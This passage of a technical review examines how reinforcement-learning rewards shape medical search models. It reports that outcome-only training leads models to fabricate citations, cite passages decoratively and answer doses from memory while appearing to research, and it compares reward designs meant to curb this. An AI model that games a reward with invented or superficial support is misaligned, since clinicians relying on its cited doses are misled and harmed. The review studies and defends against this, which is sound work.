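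Accuracy is the average over four sets of exam-style questions. To measure fabrication, the researchers took 800 of those questions and had GPT-5.5 judge whether each claim followed from the text it cited. A claim with no citation counted as fabricated. Three physicians also wrote down the claims that a good evidence summary should contain, which gave a score for completeness. Finally, GPT-5.5 graded the model's advice in 1,000 consultations from HealthBench, a collection of patient conversations with scoring criteria from physicians. (The researchers used their own scoring guide, so their HealthBench figures aren't comparable with official ones.)

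| Measure | After imitation | After outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 69.6% | 74.6% |
| Fabrication rate | 16.5% | 31.8% |
| Evidence completeness (0–100) | 65.1 | 58.7 |
| HealthBench Accuracy (0–100) | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| HealthBench Safety (0–100) | 50.5 | 51.3 |

Accuracy rose by five points while the share of unsupported claims nearly doubled. On HealthBench, accuracy improved by 9.5 points but safety improved by only 0.8 (p = 0.68). If the training had no effect on safety, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about two times in three.

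Chen and colleagues call this pattern *confident hallucination*. The name is a bit misleading, because it describes a correct answer with invented support, which in the first section's terms is true but not grounded. The experiment also did not measure confidence. A *confident error*, discussed in a later section, is a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence.

One of the paper's examples shows how a right answer can still mislead a clinician. A 62-year-old man has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and had a heart attack two years ago. The outcome-only model runs one search and finds a guideline that recommends metformin plus a drug proven to benefit the heart. It correctly recommends metformin with empagliflozin, but only one of the three claims it makes to support that choice comes from the guideline.

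The second claim is that drugs in empagliflozin's class cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial. Those events fell by 14% in the trial, and the 38% reduction was in cardiovascular deaths. The third claim is that regulators approve empagliflozin down to a kidney-function level of 20. The label text that the other version retrieved gives two thresholds, 30 for lowering blood sugar and 20 for reducing cardiovascular risk. This patient's level is 72, so the omission does him no harm, but it could matter for someone at 25 who takes the drug only for diabetes.

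Both versions also recommend 10 mg a day, the usual starting dose, but that figure appears in none of the passages printed for either trajectory. Even the version that handles evidence better seems to have supplied the dose, the most critical fact in its answer, from memory.

Chen and colleagues argue that fabrication rises during training, rather than staying at its level after imitation, because guessing from memory and adding superficial citations takes less effort than reasoning carefully from evidence. But an outcome reward doesn't penalize effort, so rewarding accuracy probably also encourages fabrication. When the model already knows the answer, a retrieved passage adds little except a chance to misread something. In their training curves, support for the claims falls steadily as accuracy rises, which is consistent with a gradual drift of this kind.

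The finding holds up fairly well to checks. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that fabrication rose from 17.2% to 32.5%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, fabrication rose from 15.2% to 30.5% while accuracy rose from 73.5% to 77.8%. Two physicians reviewed 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. GPT-5.5 was stricter than the physicians when a claim needed a small medical inference, such as concluding that a patient with a kidney-function level of 72 needs no dose adjustment because the source warns only about levels below 30. The true fabrication rates may therefore be somewhat lower than the reported ones, but a strict judge would raise the rate for both versions, so strictness can't easily explain a doubling.

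Chen and colleagues also tested the published Search-R1 model on their medical questions, and it fabricated 25.2% of its claims. That comparison is harder to interpret because Search-R1 had trained on general knowledge and the medical material was new to it. All of these findings come from one preprint and mostly from exam questions, and none of the fabrication rates separates doses from other claims.

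### Taking the evidence away

If the outcome-only model answers from memory, it should do nearly as well when its searches return nothing useful. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 800 questions by replacing every observation with text retrieved for another question chosen at random. In another run, they replaced each observation with a note that the search had found nothing relevant.

| Training | Normal passages | Irrelevant passages | No passages |
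|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Reward that also requires support | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

Irrelevant passages lowered the outcome-only model's score by about 5 points and the fully trained model's by about 17. When given passages about another patient's illness, the outcome-only model still answered more than two-thirds of the questions correctly.

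The last column covers tests without passages, where a model can only rely on memory or guess among the options. Outcome-only training raised accuracy there by about 10 points, twice the gain with normal passages. The training seems to have taught the model to answer exam questions unaided at least as much as it taught it to use a library.

The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because the scores in the "normal" column probably don't come from the same 800 questions as the other two columns. They match the averages over the complete exam sets to two decimal places. But the gap between the outcome-only and fully trained models on irrelevant passages, 69.4% against 58.5%, doesn't depend on that column.

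The experiment also differs from the altered-label test in the first section. A model that asks about a kidney drug and gets a page about headaches is right to disregard the page. Ignoring a label that gives a new, lower maximum dose would be much worse, and this experiment doesn't measure how often either model would do that. It does show that the outcome-only model can usually manage without evidence, so that model would probably also override evidence that contradicts its memory.

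The fully trained model's big drop is also not entirely a virtue, because when retrieval failed, it was 11 points less accurate than the outcome-only model. On an exam, a guess from memory carries no penalty and is often right, but a model asked for a dose should search again or decline to answer if its search results are useless. Accuracy scores alone don't show whether the model did either.

In a small project at Stanford, students found a cruder form of the same problem, which they called *decorative citation*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model five textbook passages per exam question and trained it with GRPO to choose which ones to use. The trained models cited exactly one passage in 96.6% of responses, usually the first, and the number they cited was almost unrelated to how relevant the passages were. In one response, the model cited a passage, noted that it didn't contain the value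 it needed, and concluded "therefore" that the answer was A. This is weak evidence about outcome rewards in particular, because the reward also penalized each passage used, the model was already citing about one passage per question after imitation training, and none of the training beat the original model's accuracy.

### How an average hid the decline

A developer could easily miss all this. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate each response on five qualities, each from 0 (worst) to 5 (best), and averaged the ratings into a single reliability score.

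| Quality | After imitation | After outcome-only training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | +0.60 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | +0.30 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | +0.78 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | −0.43 |
| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | −0.10 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 | +0.23 |

Three of the five ratings mostly reflect whether the response is right, on topic and coherent. They rose by a total of 1.68, while the two that concern evidence fell by 0.53. The average therefore improved, and anyone looking only at the average would conclude that outcome-only training had made the model more reliable.

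The overall HealthBench score can also be misleading. It rose from 55.8 to 60.2, driven by accuracy and comprehensiveness, while safety barely changed and communication fell by about two points. In a system that gives doses, a better average does little to make up for the harm if the model has become worse at showing where its figures come from, so fabrication and safety each need a separate measure.

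### When the model stops using its tools

Chen and colleagues' model still appeared to do research, with searches and numbered citations. Training on longer tasks can also gradually reduce the searching itself. In *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents*, Jeong (2026) built a simulated training environment in which a task may require the model to read a patient's history, order laboratory tests, check for drug interactions and choose a treatment. It contains more than 3,600 tasks in ten clinical areas, 135 tools and 828,000 searchable passages. Jeong trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning, without an imitation stage first.

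The environment's reward covers more than the final answer. Accuracy has a weight of 0.25, calling the expected tools and behaving safely have weights of 0.20 each, and other criteria, such as format and coherence, have smaller weights. A critical safety violation, such as a dangerous dose or an ignored contraindication, caps the whole score at 0.1. But the model receives this score only once, at the end of the task, and GRPO applies it equally to every turn. A useful drug interaction check in turn two therefore gets the same credit as a pointless search in turn five.

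Jeong reports that conversations with several tool calls degrade into long monologues. He attributes this to a lack of feedback along the way, which leads the model to write more and more to raise its chances of including the right answer. Longer responses then leave less reason to call tools, and the model writes even more to make up for the missing calls.

The proposed remedy gives the model feedback at every turn. A second copy of the model acts as a teacher, and its weights follow a slow-moving average of the student's. The teacher also sees a hint about whether the attempt succeeded, such as "Revisit the differential diagnosis", which the student never sees. Training pushes the student's choice of words at each turn towards the teacher's, on top of the usual GRPO update. The reward also shrinks as correct responses approach the length limit. Jeong built the method up in stages:

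| Version of the teacher | Turns per task | Accuracy on 307 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic fresh copy of the student | fell from 7.65 to 5.52 | fell from 56.9% to 49.3% |
| Slow-moving average | fell from 7.82 to 6.23 | 53.8% at step 40 |
| Slow-moving average, hints and length control | steady at 7.0–7.4 | 61.1% at step 60 |

With the hints but no length control, responses grew until 91.7% hit the length limit by step 40, and accuracy dropped to 49.0%. The hints had apparently encouraged detailed reasoning.

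These figures show that tool use can decline during training, but they don't establish that the end-of-task reward is the cause. The falling turn counts come from incomplete versions of the remedy, in which the teacher may have caused some of the decline. The problem reported for plain GRPO is milder. Its average response length swung between 7,700 and 10,800 tokens (the fragments of text a model writes in). A model that still takes 5.5 turns per task also hasn't collapsed into answering in a single turn.

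Plain GRPO also reached a slightly higher peak on the held-out tasks, 62.0%, so the remedy's main benefit there was steadier training. The remedy did better on some outside tests, scoring 66.2% against 58.0% on the exam set MedMCQA. The choice of reinforcement learning method may matter too. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO's reward could collapse after many steps, while PPO, an older method that trains an extra network to estimate future reward, remained stable.

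The number of searches rose during training in Search-R1, so rewarding only the final answer doesn't always discourage searching. The effect may depend on whether tools help. Before reinforcement learning, Jeong's model scored 83.8% on medical questions from MMLU, a general exam set, when it simply picked an option, but 60.6% when it worked through the questions with tools. The lower score was due to unnecessary tool calls and errors in converting answers to the required format. On questions like these, rewarding correct answers encourages a model to avoid using tools.

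## Rewarding and penalising the decision to search

Developers can make a model look things up more or less often by rewarding or penalising the searches themselves. The aim is to correct two errors. *Over-search* means searching when the model can already answer from memory, or continuing after it has enough evidence. *Under-search* means answering from memory when memory isn't good enough, or stopping the search too soon.

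When the question is about a dose, skipping a needed search can do far more harm than running a needless one. A needless look-up of the maximum Tylenol dose wastes a few seconds, but a skipped look-up on methotrexate could lead to a weekly dose being taken daily. Yet most of the designs below are meant to reduce over-search, and three of them were tested only on general-knowledge questions.

Needless searches are worth discouraging because every call adds a delay and returns text that makes each later step take more computation. Irrelevant text can also distract the model. *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical search model that sometimes makes dozens of calls per question. When the model's input grew too long, the program running it deleted all the earlier searches and let the model start again from the question. This raised its score on BrowseComp, a test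 of hard web searches, from 47.0% to 57.6%. Some of that gain probably came from having a second try, but the deleted results can't have been helping much.

### A flat charge for every call

The simplest design subtracts a fixed amount *c* for each of the *N* searches in a trajectory:

reward = score for the answer − c × N.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, tested a penalty of this kind on general-knowledge questions. They first trained a model with an outcome reward alone, and by step 50 it searched on almost every question. By the end of training, about half its searches came after it had found enough evidence. In the medical experiments of the previous section, models drifted the other way, towards answering from memory. Search helps much more on general-knowledge questions, which probably explains the difference.

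Adding the search penalty sharply cut the number of searches, but accuracy fell below that of the outcome-only model, and training collapsed at around step 250. A flat penalty applies equally to searches the model needs and searches it doesn't, so the easiest way to avoid it is to stop searching.

GRPO also greatly amplifies a small search penalty. Suppose four attempts at a question all give the right answer, two from memory and two after one search each, and each search reduces the reward by 0.05. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.975 and their standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the two attempts that searched had given wrong answers and scored 0, their advantages would also have been −1.

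Cutting the penalty to 0.001 wouldn't change this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks along with the penalty. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for bonuses, showing that a smaller bonus has almost the same effect when every attempt has the same answer score.

### Charging only for wasted searches

Tang and colleagues designed SAAS to charge for a search only when the model could have done without it. For each training question, the current model makes eight attempts, four with search switched off and four with it available. The results determine the charge:

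| Result of the attempts | Label | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the four memory-only attempts are right | No search needed | 0.05 × N |
| No memory-only attempt is right, but at least one with search available is | Search needed | 0.05 × max(0, N − N_min) |
| Anything else | Undetermined | None |

N_min is the fewest searches in any correct attempt from the group with search available. If one correct attempt used two searches and another used five, the second receives a penalty of 0.15 for its three extra searches.

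The full reward is

R = F1 − (charge, if F1 = 1),

where F1 measures how closely the words of the answer match the reference, from 0 to 1. Only a fully correct answer pays the charge, so a model can't improve a wrong answer's score by searching less. The limit is five searches per trajectory, so even the most wasteful correct answer still scores 0.75.

The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so SAAS repeats the comparison throughout training to keep the labels up to date. It also starts with an outcome reward alone and adds the penalties only when accuracy on a validation set stops improving, so that the model learns to search before it learns to search sparingly.

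| Model | Accuracy, outcome reward → SAAS | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 46.5% → 45.8% | 2.26 → 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 53.6% → 52.8% | 2.21 → 1.25 |

On average across seven sets of general-knowledge questions, SAAS cut searching by 43% to 67%, but accuracy fell slightly for all three models. Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe this as reducing over-search without compromising accuracy.

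The averages also don't show which kinds of question the losses came from. The 7-billion-parameter model did as well as before on TriviaQA, whose trivia questions mostly need one fact. But it lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, which require facts from several pages. A question about a dose that depends on kidney function is more like those questions than like trivia.

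Tang and colleagues report two measures of over-search. The outcome-only 7-billion-parameter model searched on every question it could have answered from memory, and SAAS reduced this to 45.9%. They don't report under-search, or how often the model stopped searching on questions it couldn't answer from memory. Under-search would matter more for doses.

Both the timing and the updating of the penalties seem to matter. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9% when the researchers applied the penalties from the start, and to 42.8% when they fixed the labels before training. The threshold for "no search needed" also made a difference. Accuracy was 43.1% when the threshold was one correct memory-only attempt, 43.7% when it was three, and 43.0% when it was four.

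N_min could discourage careful checking in medicine. The 80-year-old man from the earlier sections needs a reduced dose because of his kidney clearance. In a careful trajectory, the model opens the label and then calls a calculator. In a careless one, it opens the label and correctly guesses that an 80-year-old should get the reduced dose. If calculator calls count as searches, the lucky guess sets N_min at one, and the careful trajectory is penalised for its calculator call.

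### Checking whether the answer relied on the search

SAAS gives full credit for a correct answer after one necessary search, even if the model ignored the results and gave a figure from memory. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to reward a search only to the extent that it was needed and the answer relied on it.

The method trains two small classifiers on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The first reads the activations at the end of the prompt and gives *b*, an estimate of the probability that the model could answer correctly without searching. The second reads them at the final answer and gives *d*, an estimate of the probability that the answer would change if the retrieved passages were deleted.

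The training labels for these classifiers come from experiments on the model. For *b*, the researchers switch off search and check whether the model still answers correctly. For *d*, they delete the retrieved passages just before the final answer and check whether the model's new answer differs. Running these experiments on every trajectory would take a lot of computation, so they run them on 300 questions and use the classifiers to estimate the rest.

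The reward is then:

- 1 + 0.5b for a correct answer without searching;
- 1 + 0.6d(1 − b) for a correct answer after searching, minus 0.02 if the model searched more than once;
- 0.05 for a wrong answer;
- −0.1 for an answer in an invalid format.

This would separate the attempts that earned equal rewards in the first section's Tylenol example. Suppose the model rarely remembers the maximum dose, so b is 0.1. An attempt that finds the label and relies on it, with d at 0.9, scores 1.49. An attempt that searches but gives a figure from memory, with d at 0.1, scores 1.05, the same as a lucky answer without a search.

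The deletion experiment may be flawed because it leaves the model's earlier reasoning in place. If the model has already written "the label gives 100 mg", it can still answer 100 mg after the drug label is deleted, and its answer will seem not to have relied on the search. Cheng and colleagues checked for this by deleting the reasoning too, and the resulting labels matched the originals in at least 93% of cases. Agreement might be lower for doses, since models often copy the figure into their reasoning before they answer.

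Cheng and colleagues compared Search-G1 with their own versions of other methods, averaging four training runs for each. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. For the last column, the researchers took correct answers that followed a search and replaced the key fact in the retrieved text, much like in the altered-label test in the first section.

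| Training | Exact-match accuracy | Searches per question | Kept the old answer after the fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.7% | 3.09 | 4.6% |
| SAAS | 48.6% | 2.05 | 3.8% |
| Search-G1 | 51.2% | 1.86 | 2.8% |

Search-G1 clearly beats the version of Search-R1 that adds a bonus for answering directly. But its accuracy lead over the best competing method is only 1.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to +4.0), so the two may be equally accurate. The search counts also depend heavily on the setup. SAAS averaged 0.74 searches on Natural Questions in its own paper but 2.05 in this comparison, with the same base model.

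The last column shows that all three models nearly always followed the altered text. This is only partly reassuring, because the base model could answer just 21% of these questions unaided, so it seldom had a confident memory that conflicted with the text. The medical model in the previous section answered about two-thirds of its exam questions without useful passages, so it might stick to its memory far more often.

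On 2WikiMultiHopQA, removing the 0.02 charge for repeated searches raised the average number of searches from 2.50 to 3.14 and lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 44.9%, which supports the argument about distraction. Removing the credit for relying on evidence cut the average to 1.80 searches and lowered accuracy slightly, to 46.3%. It also caused the biggest drop, from 0.978 to 0.829, in a combined score for keeping correct direct answers and changing searched answers when the evidence changes. The reliance credit therefore seems to protect against searching too little as well as searching without using the results.

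The classifiers soon go out of date. A good classifier usually gives a higher score to a question the model can answer from memory than to one it can't. By update 150, a classifier fixed at the start did this about half the time, no better than chance. One that was regularly retrained did so about 80% of the time. A hospital would have the same problem if it updated its model but kept an old estimate of what the model knew.

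### Paying for searches that find something

Another option is to reward searches that find new evidence, without rewarding or penalising the number of searches. Huang and colleagues built 14,000 training questions from linked facts in Wikipedia and recorded which passages support each fact. One question asks which dynasty the father of a twelfth-century Burmese king belonged to, so the model has to identify the king, then his father, then the dynasty.

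Let φ_t be the share of the required facts that the model's searches have found by search *t*. The credit for that search is

e_t = max(0, φ_t − the highest earlier φ).

If the first search finds one of three facts, it earns 1/3. Finding the same passage again earns nothing.

The researchers tried two ways of using this credit. The first adds it to the score for the whole trajectory:

R = F1 + 0.25 × Σ e_t.

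A trajectory that finds all the evidence but gives a wrong answer can then score 0.25 instead of 0. But GRPO still gives every search in the trajectory the same advantage. The second method compares the evidence each query found with what other attempts found at the same step, then gives credit directly to the words of that query. A query that found less than the others can receive negative credit.

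Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on seven sets of general-knowledge questions:

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 51.25 |
| Credit for the whole trajectory | 52.64 |
| Credit for the query that found the evidence | 54.34 |
| The same credit, shuffled among attempts | 52.22 |

Shuffling kept the total credit the same but often gave it to the wrong queries. This removed about two-thirds of the gain, so it matters which query gets the credit. The benefit was larger on questions that need several facts (4.8 points) than on simpler ones (1.2 points).

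Although this method doesn't penalise searches, the average number on a separate set of questions rose only from 2.45 to 2.55, while the share of required evidence found rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. When the outcome-only model and the new one had found the same share of the evidence, they scored about equally well. The training therefore improved the model's ability to find evidence, with little sign that it improved how the model used it. TxAgent, the drug-question system described earlier, had usually found enough evidence when it failed, so this kind of credit might not help it much.

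The need for labelled evidence is another obstacle, although the standard sections in drug labels would make this work easier. Huang and colleagues also tried a simpler signal, which gives credit as soon as the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text. It did nearly as well, with an average F1 of 53.51. It would be riskier for doses, because a figure like "3,000 mg" appears on the labels of many drugs.

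Partial credit suits diagnosis because a search that returns the right disease among several candidates is progress, even if the model then picks the wrong one. A reward can score the search and the diagnosis separately.

### Limiting long searches in medicine

QuarkMedSearch, the medical model mentioned above, handles the problem without charging for calls at all. Lin and colleagues started from Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for long web searches, and trained it on difficult Chinese medical questions. They first used imitation, then GRPO with this reward:

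- 1.0 for a correct answer in the right format;
- 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format;
- 0 for anything else.

The researchers control search length in other ways. They run several models on each training question, keep only the shortest correct trajectory for imitation, and discard trajectories with repeated or near-identical queries. In testing, the model can make at most 128 calls and has room for about 128,000 tokens.

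Searches became shorter during reinforcement learning even though the reward has no term for length. The average number of calls used to reach a correct answer fell from 28.1 to 24.0 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp and from 40.0 to 37.1 on the English version. The share of Chinese questions that the model finished within its limits also rose, from 67.6% to 72.5%. A trajectory that hits a limit is less likely to earn a reward, which probably gives the model some incentive to search efficiently.

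The advantage of a limit like this over a flat penalty is that it discourages the hundredth call but puts almost no pressure on the first, which is often the one that matters for a dose. The limit can still do harm, because QuarkMedSearch has to answer once it reaches the limit, even if it hasn't found enough evidence.

Lin and colleagues tested the model on 140 medical questions that experts had checked:

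| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 40.7% |
| After imitation of short trajectories | 50.0% |
| After imitation of long trajectories | 52.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.7% |

Most of the gain came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 3.5 points, or about five questions. These ablations don't show how much choosing the shortest trajectories contributed.

Another ablation tested the format part of the reward. When the model could earn format points even for a wrong answer, its formatting steadily improved while its accuracy went up and down without a clear gain. When only correct answers could earn them, both improved. SAAS and Search-G1 follow a similar rule, since only correct answers can gain or lose anything through their search terms. (MedAgent-R1's reward has small terms for relevance and brevity, which the next section covers.)

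The choice of training questions may matter as much as the reward. Lin and colleagues started from rare diseases, drugs and other obscure topics, then repeatedly asked a strong Qwen model to answer each question without tools. If it could, they made the question harder. Training therefore rarely rewarded the model being trained for relying on memory.

That doesn't teach the model what to do when its memory is usually right. In one published example, QuarkMedSearch made 29 calls to answer a question about a rare blood disorder but relied on memory for textbook facts about DNA repair. Lin and colleagues present this as an efficient use of searches, and it was for that question. But a common drug's maximum dose is also a textbook fact, and relying on memory for it would be risky.

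### What a charge does to rare, harmful errors

Suppose a model remembers the dose of a common drug correctly 95% of the time. If it looks the dose up, it gets it right 99% of the time, but the call costs 0.1. With a reward of 1 for a right dose and 0 for a wrong one, the expected rewards are:

- from memory: 0.95;
- with a look-up: 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89.

Searching doesn't pay. Over 1,000 questions, answering from memory saves 1,000 calls and gives 50 wrong doses instead of 10.

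The trouble is that this reward treats a wrong dose as nothing worse than a missed point. If a wrong dose instead costs a penalty *L*, the expected rewards become 0.95 − 0.05L from memory and 0.89 − 0.01L with a look-up. Searching pays once

0.04(1 + L) > 0.1,

so L must exceed 1.5.

The penalty for a wrong answer has to be larger when errors are rarer. If memory is right 99% of the time and look-up 99.9%, the penalty L must exceed about 10 for training to favour look-up. As a model's memory improves, the same deduction for searching becomes more likely to stop it looking things up, even though each remaining error is as dangerous as before.

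In GRPO, even a huge penalty L for wrong answers may not be enough to encourage look-ups. In groups of four attempts, two from memory and two with a look-up, all four are right about 88% of the time at the original accuracy rates. Their rewards then differ only by the charge for looking up, so each look-up gets an advantage of −1. In another 9% of groups, exactly one memory answer is wrong and both look-ups are right. Each look-up then gets a positive advantage, but it can't exceed about +0.58 however large L is, because the penalty also increases the standard deviation. The remaining groups are too rare to make up the difference, so training still discourages look-ups.

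Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would restore the threshold of 1.5. Removing questions that the model nearly always gets right would also reduce the problem, but it would remove many common doses from training.

SAAS and Search-G1 would not solve this example either. If the model is 95% accurate from memory, SAAS would almost always label the question "no search needed". Even if the model guessed right only half the time, the question would get that label in 69% of cases, because the label requires only two correct attempts out of four. A correct look-up then scores 0.95, so the expected reward for looking up the answer is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94, slightly below the 0.95 expected for answering from memory.

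Search-G1 favours memory more strongly. If *b* is 0.95 and the answer relies fully on the label, a correct look-up scores 1.03 and a correct answer from memory scores 1.48. If look-ups are right 99% of the time, answering from memory has the higher expected reward for any dose the model remembers correctly more than about 79% of the time. Neither method was meant for doses, and this trade-off would be sensible for trivia questions.

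The penalty for searching doesn't have to be the same for every question. SAAS and Search-G1 vary it according to what the model knows, and a medical developer could also vary it according to how much harm a wrong answer would do. For example, the developer could label every question about a dose or contraindication "search needed" and allow the first few searches without a penalty. A program could find most dosing questions by looking for a number with a unit in the reference answers, which the developer has during training.

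If searches carry no penalty, the model has no reason to avoid them, but it also has little reason to search when its memory is usually right. A stricter rule would reward a dose only if the model had looked it up. The model could still search and then give the figure it remembered, so the developer would also need to reward reliance on the retrieved text, as Search-G1 does, or check the citation. None of these papers tests such a rule on doses.

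## Rewarding claims that the cited source supports

The full version of MedAgent-R1 comes close to the stricter rule described above. A right answer earns credit only if the model has searched and every claim in its evidence summary follows from text it cites. The outcome-only version fabricated support for 31.8% of its claims.

### How the reward works

Chen and colleagues score each trajectory with

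R = accuracy × gate + 0.2 × relevance + 0.5 × support − 0.1 × calls.

- *Accuracy* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- *Support* is the average support score of the claims, provided every claim scores above 0.7. If any claim falls short, support for the whole trajectory is −0.5.
- The *gate* is 1 if support is positive and 0 otherwise.
- *Relevance* is the share of searches that returned text close in meaning to the query.
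- *Calls* is the number of retrieval calls divided by eight, up to a maximum of 1.

The threshold applies to each claim so that well-supported statements can't make up for an invented figure. Suppose three claims score 0.95 and the fourth, a dose from memory, scores 0.1. Their average is 0.74, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. Under the per-claim rule, the summary fails and the model gets no credit for a correct answer. A claim without a citation scores 0 and also fails, so a model that never searches always gets the −0.5.

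A claim is scored on whichever of its cited observations supports it best, so a model could improve its chances of a high score by running more searches and citing all the results. Chen and colleagues added the penalty for calls to discourage this. The penalty is small, at 0.0125 per call, and an extra search offsets this if it raises average support by 0.025, other things being equal.

### The entailment model

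The support scores come from an *entailment model*, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. Here the first text is an observation and the second is one sentence of the evidence summary. If a label gives a maximum of 3,000 mg in 24 hours, it follows that 4,000 mg in that time is too much, but not that the drug is safe in pregnancy, even if that is true. The classifier doesn't check whether the label itself is correct.

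Chen and colleagues built theirs from DeBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text, and trained it on sentence pairs from general, clinical and school science sources. They chose the 0.7 threshold by trying different values on 200 annotated pairs. At that threshold, the classifier caught 84.2% of the unsupported claims, and 87.5% of the claims it flagged really were unsupported. (The paper gives the same two percentages for a different task, matching claims to a list written by physicians, so one pair may be a mistake.)

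The classifier therefore misses about one unsupported claim in six. False alarms matter too, because a single one cancels the credit for a right answer. If half of the 200 pairs were unsupported, the classifier wrongly flagged about 12 of the 100 supported claims. A summary with three supported claims would then pass only about two-thirds of the time.

Long passages may cause the classifier to reject more correct citations. It reads at most 512 tokens, but one search of the guidelines and drug labels can return five passages of about that length each. If the limit applies to all five together, the classifier would miss a dose in the second passage and reject a claim that cites it correctly.

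The classifier also doesn't see the question, which contains the patient's details. For the 80-year-old man whose kidney clearance is about 42 mL per minute, a label can support the claim "halve the dose below 50 mL per minute", but it can't by itself support "this patient should take half the dose". The model is therefore more likely to be rewarded for general statements about a drug than for statements about the patient, even though the question is about that patient.

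The biggest gap for doses is that the classifier checks only the evidence summary, not the final answer. This probably explains why, in the earlier diabetes example, even the fully trained model recommended 10 mg of empagliflozin without a source for the figure. The dose appeared in the answer, where the reward doesn't require a citation. To ensure that doses are supported, a developer would have to check the answer too, or require the model to include every figure from the answer in the summary.

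### Four attempts at a dose

Suppose someone asks for the maximum daily dose of Extra Strength Tylenol, which is 3,000 mg. The table shows scores for four attempts, assuming every search is relevant, supported claims average 0.9, and each attempt with a search uses 40% of the call budget (a little over three calls). The last column gives the GRPO advantages if these four attempts form a group.

| Attempt | Accuracy × gate | Relevance | Support | Calls | Reward | Advantage |
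|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 mg, citing the product's label | 1 | +0.20 | +0.45 | −0.04 | 1.61 | +1.55 |
| 4,000 mg, citing a page on the drug's general ceiling | 0 | +0.20 | +0.45 | −0.04 | 0.61 | +0.19 |
| 3,000 mg from memory, citing a page without a dose | 0 | +0.20 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.76 |
| 3,000 mg from memory, no search | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.98 |

A wrong dose with a good citation earns a much higher reward than the right dose from memory. In this group, training would even make the 4,000 mg attempt slightly more likely. That looks perverse, since only the wrong dose could hurt someone.

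The ranking makes more sense as a way to train habits. A model that answers from memory will be right about some drugs and wrong about others, and a reader can't tell which. When a wrong answer is supported, a pharmacist can open the citation and see that it covers acetaminophen in general instead of this product. Whenever an attempt finds the right label, it scores a full point more than the wrong but supported answer.

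When no attempt in a group finds the right label, the highest-scoring attempts may be those that faithfully cite the wrong page. The reward also gives the model no reason to admit that it couldn't find a dose. An attempt that declines to answer but makes well-supported claims scores at most 0.61, the same as a wrong dose, so guessing doesn't lower the score and might add a point.

Subtracting 1 for a wrong dose would change this. It would lower the 4,000 mg attempt to −0.39, the worst score in the table, and make declining better than a guess that is probably wrong. Chen and colleagues didn't test such a penalty.

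### What the reward achieved

With the full reward, the fabrication rate fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%, half a point above the outcome-only model. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| Without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Without the gate or the support term | 74.8% | 28.5% | 61.3 |
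| Without the relevance term | 73.4% | 6.5% | 79.8 |
| Without the charge for calls | 74.9% | 5.8% | 81.5 |
| Without masking during imitation | 73.9% | 9.2% | 76.5 |

Without the gate, the third attempt in the Tylenol example would score 0.91 instead of −0.09. It would still score less than the supported answer, so the support term alone more than halves fabrication. Adding the gate removes most of the rest. Accuracy barely changes with or without the gate.

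The last row shows that fabrication nearly doubled without the masking described earlier. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model partly memorising the evidence during imitation.

The model doesn't seem to have lowered its fabrication rate by making fewer or vaguer claims, even though the reward has no term for completeness. Completeness rose well above the outcome-only model's 58.7, and the model named slightly more medical entities per sentence (2.3 against 2.1). The method doesn't depend much on the particular classifier, since a version of DeBERTa with no medical training still gave a completeness score of 79.5.

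When the researchers kept the gate but cut the weight of the support term from 0.5 to 0.1, completeness dropped to 65.3, about where it was after imitation. This is hard to explain, because the gate alone deducts a full point for a correct but unsupported answer and so should have produced much of the gain in completeness at any weight. Raising the weight to 1.0 increased completeness to 86.2 but led to hedging and lowered accuracy by about a point.

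On HealthBench, the collection of patient consultations, the model's safety score was 64.5, 13.2 points above the outcome-only model's (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.9). OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 61.5 with the same tools, but it was more accurate on the exam questions, at 84.3%.

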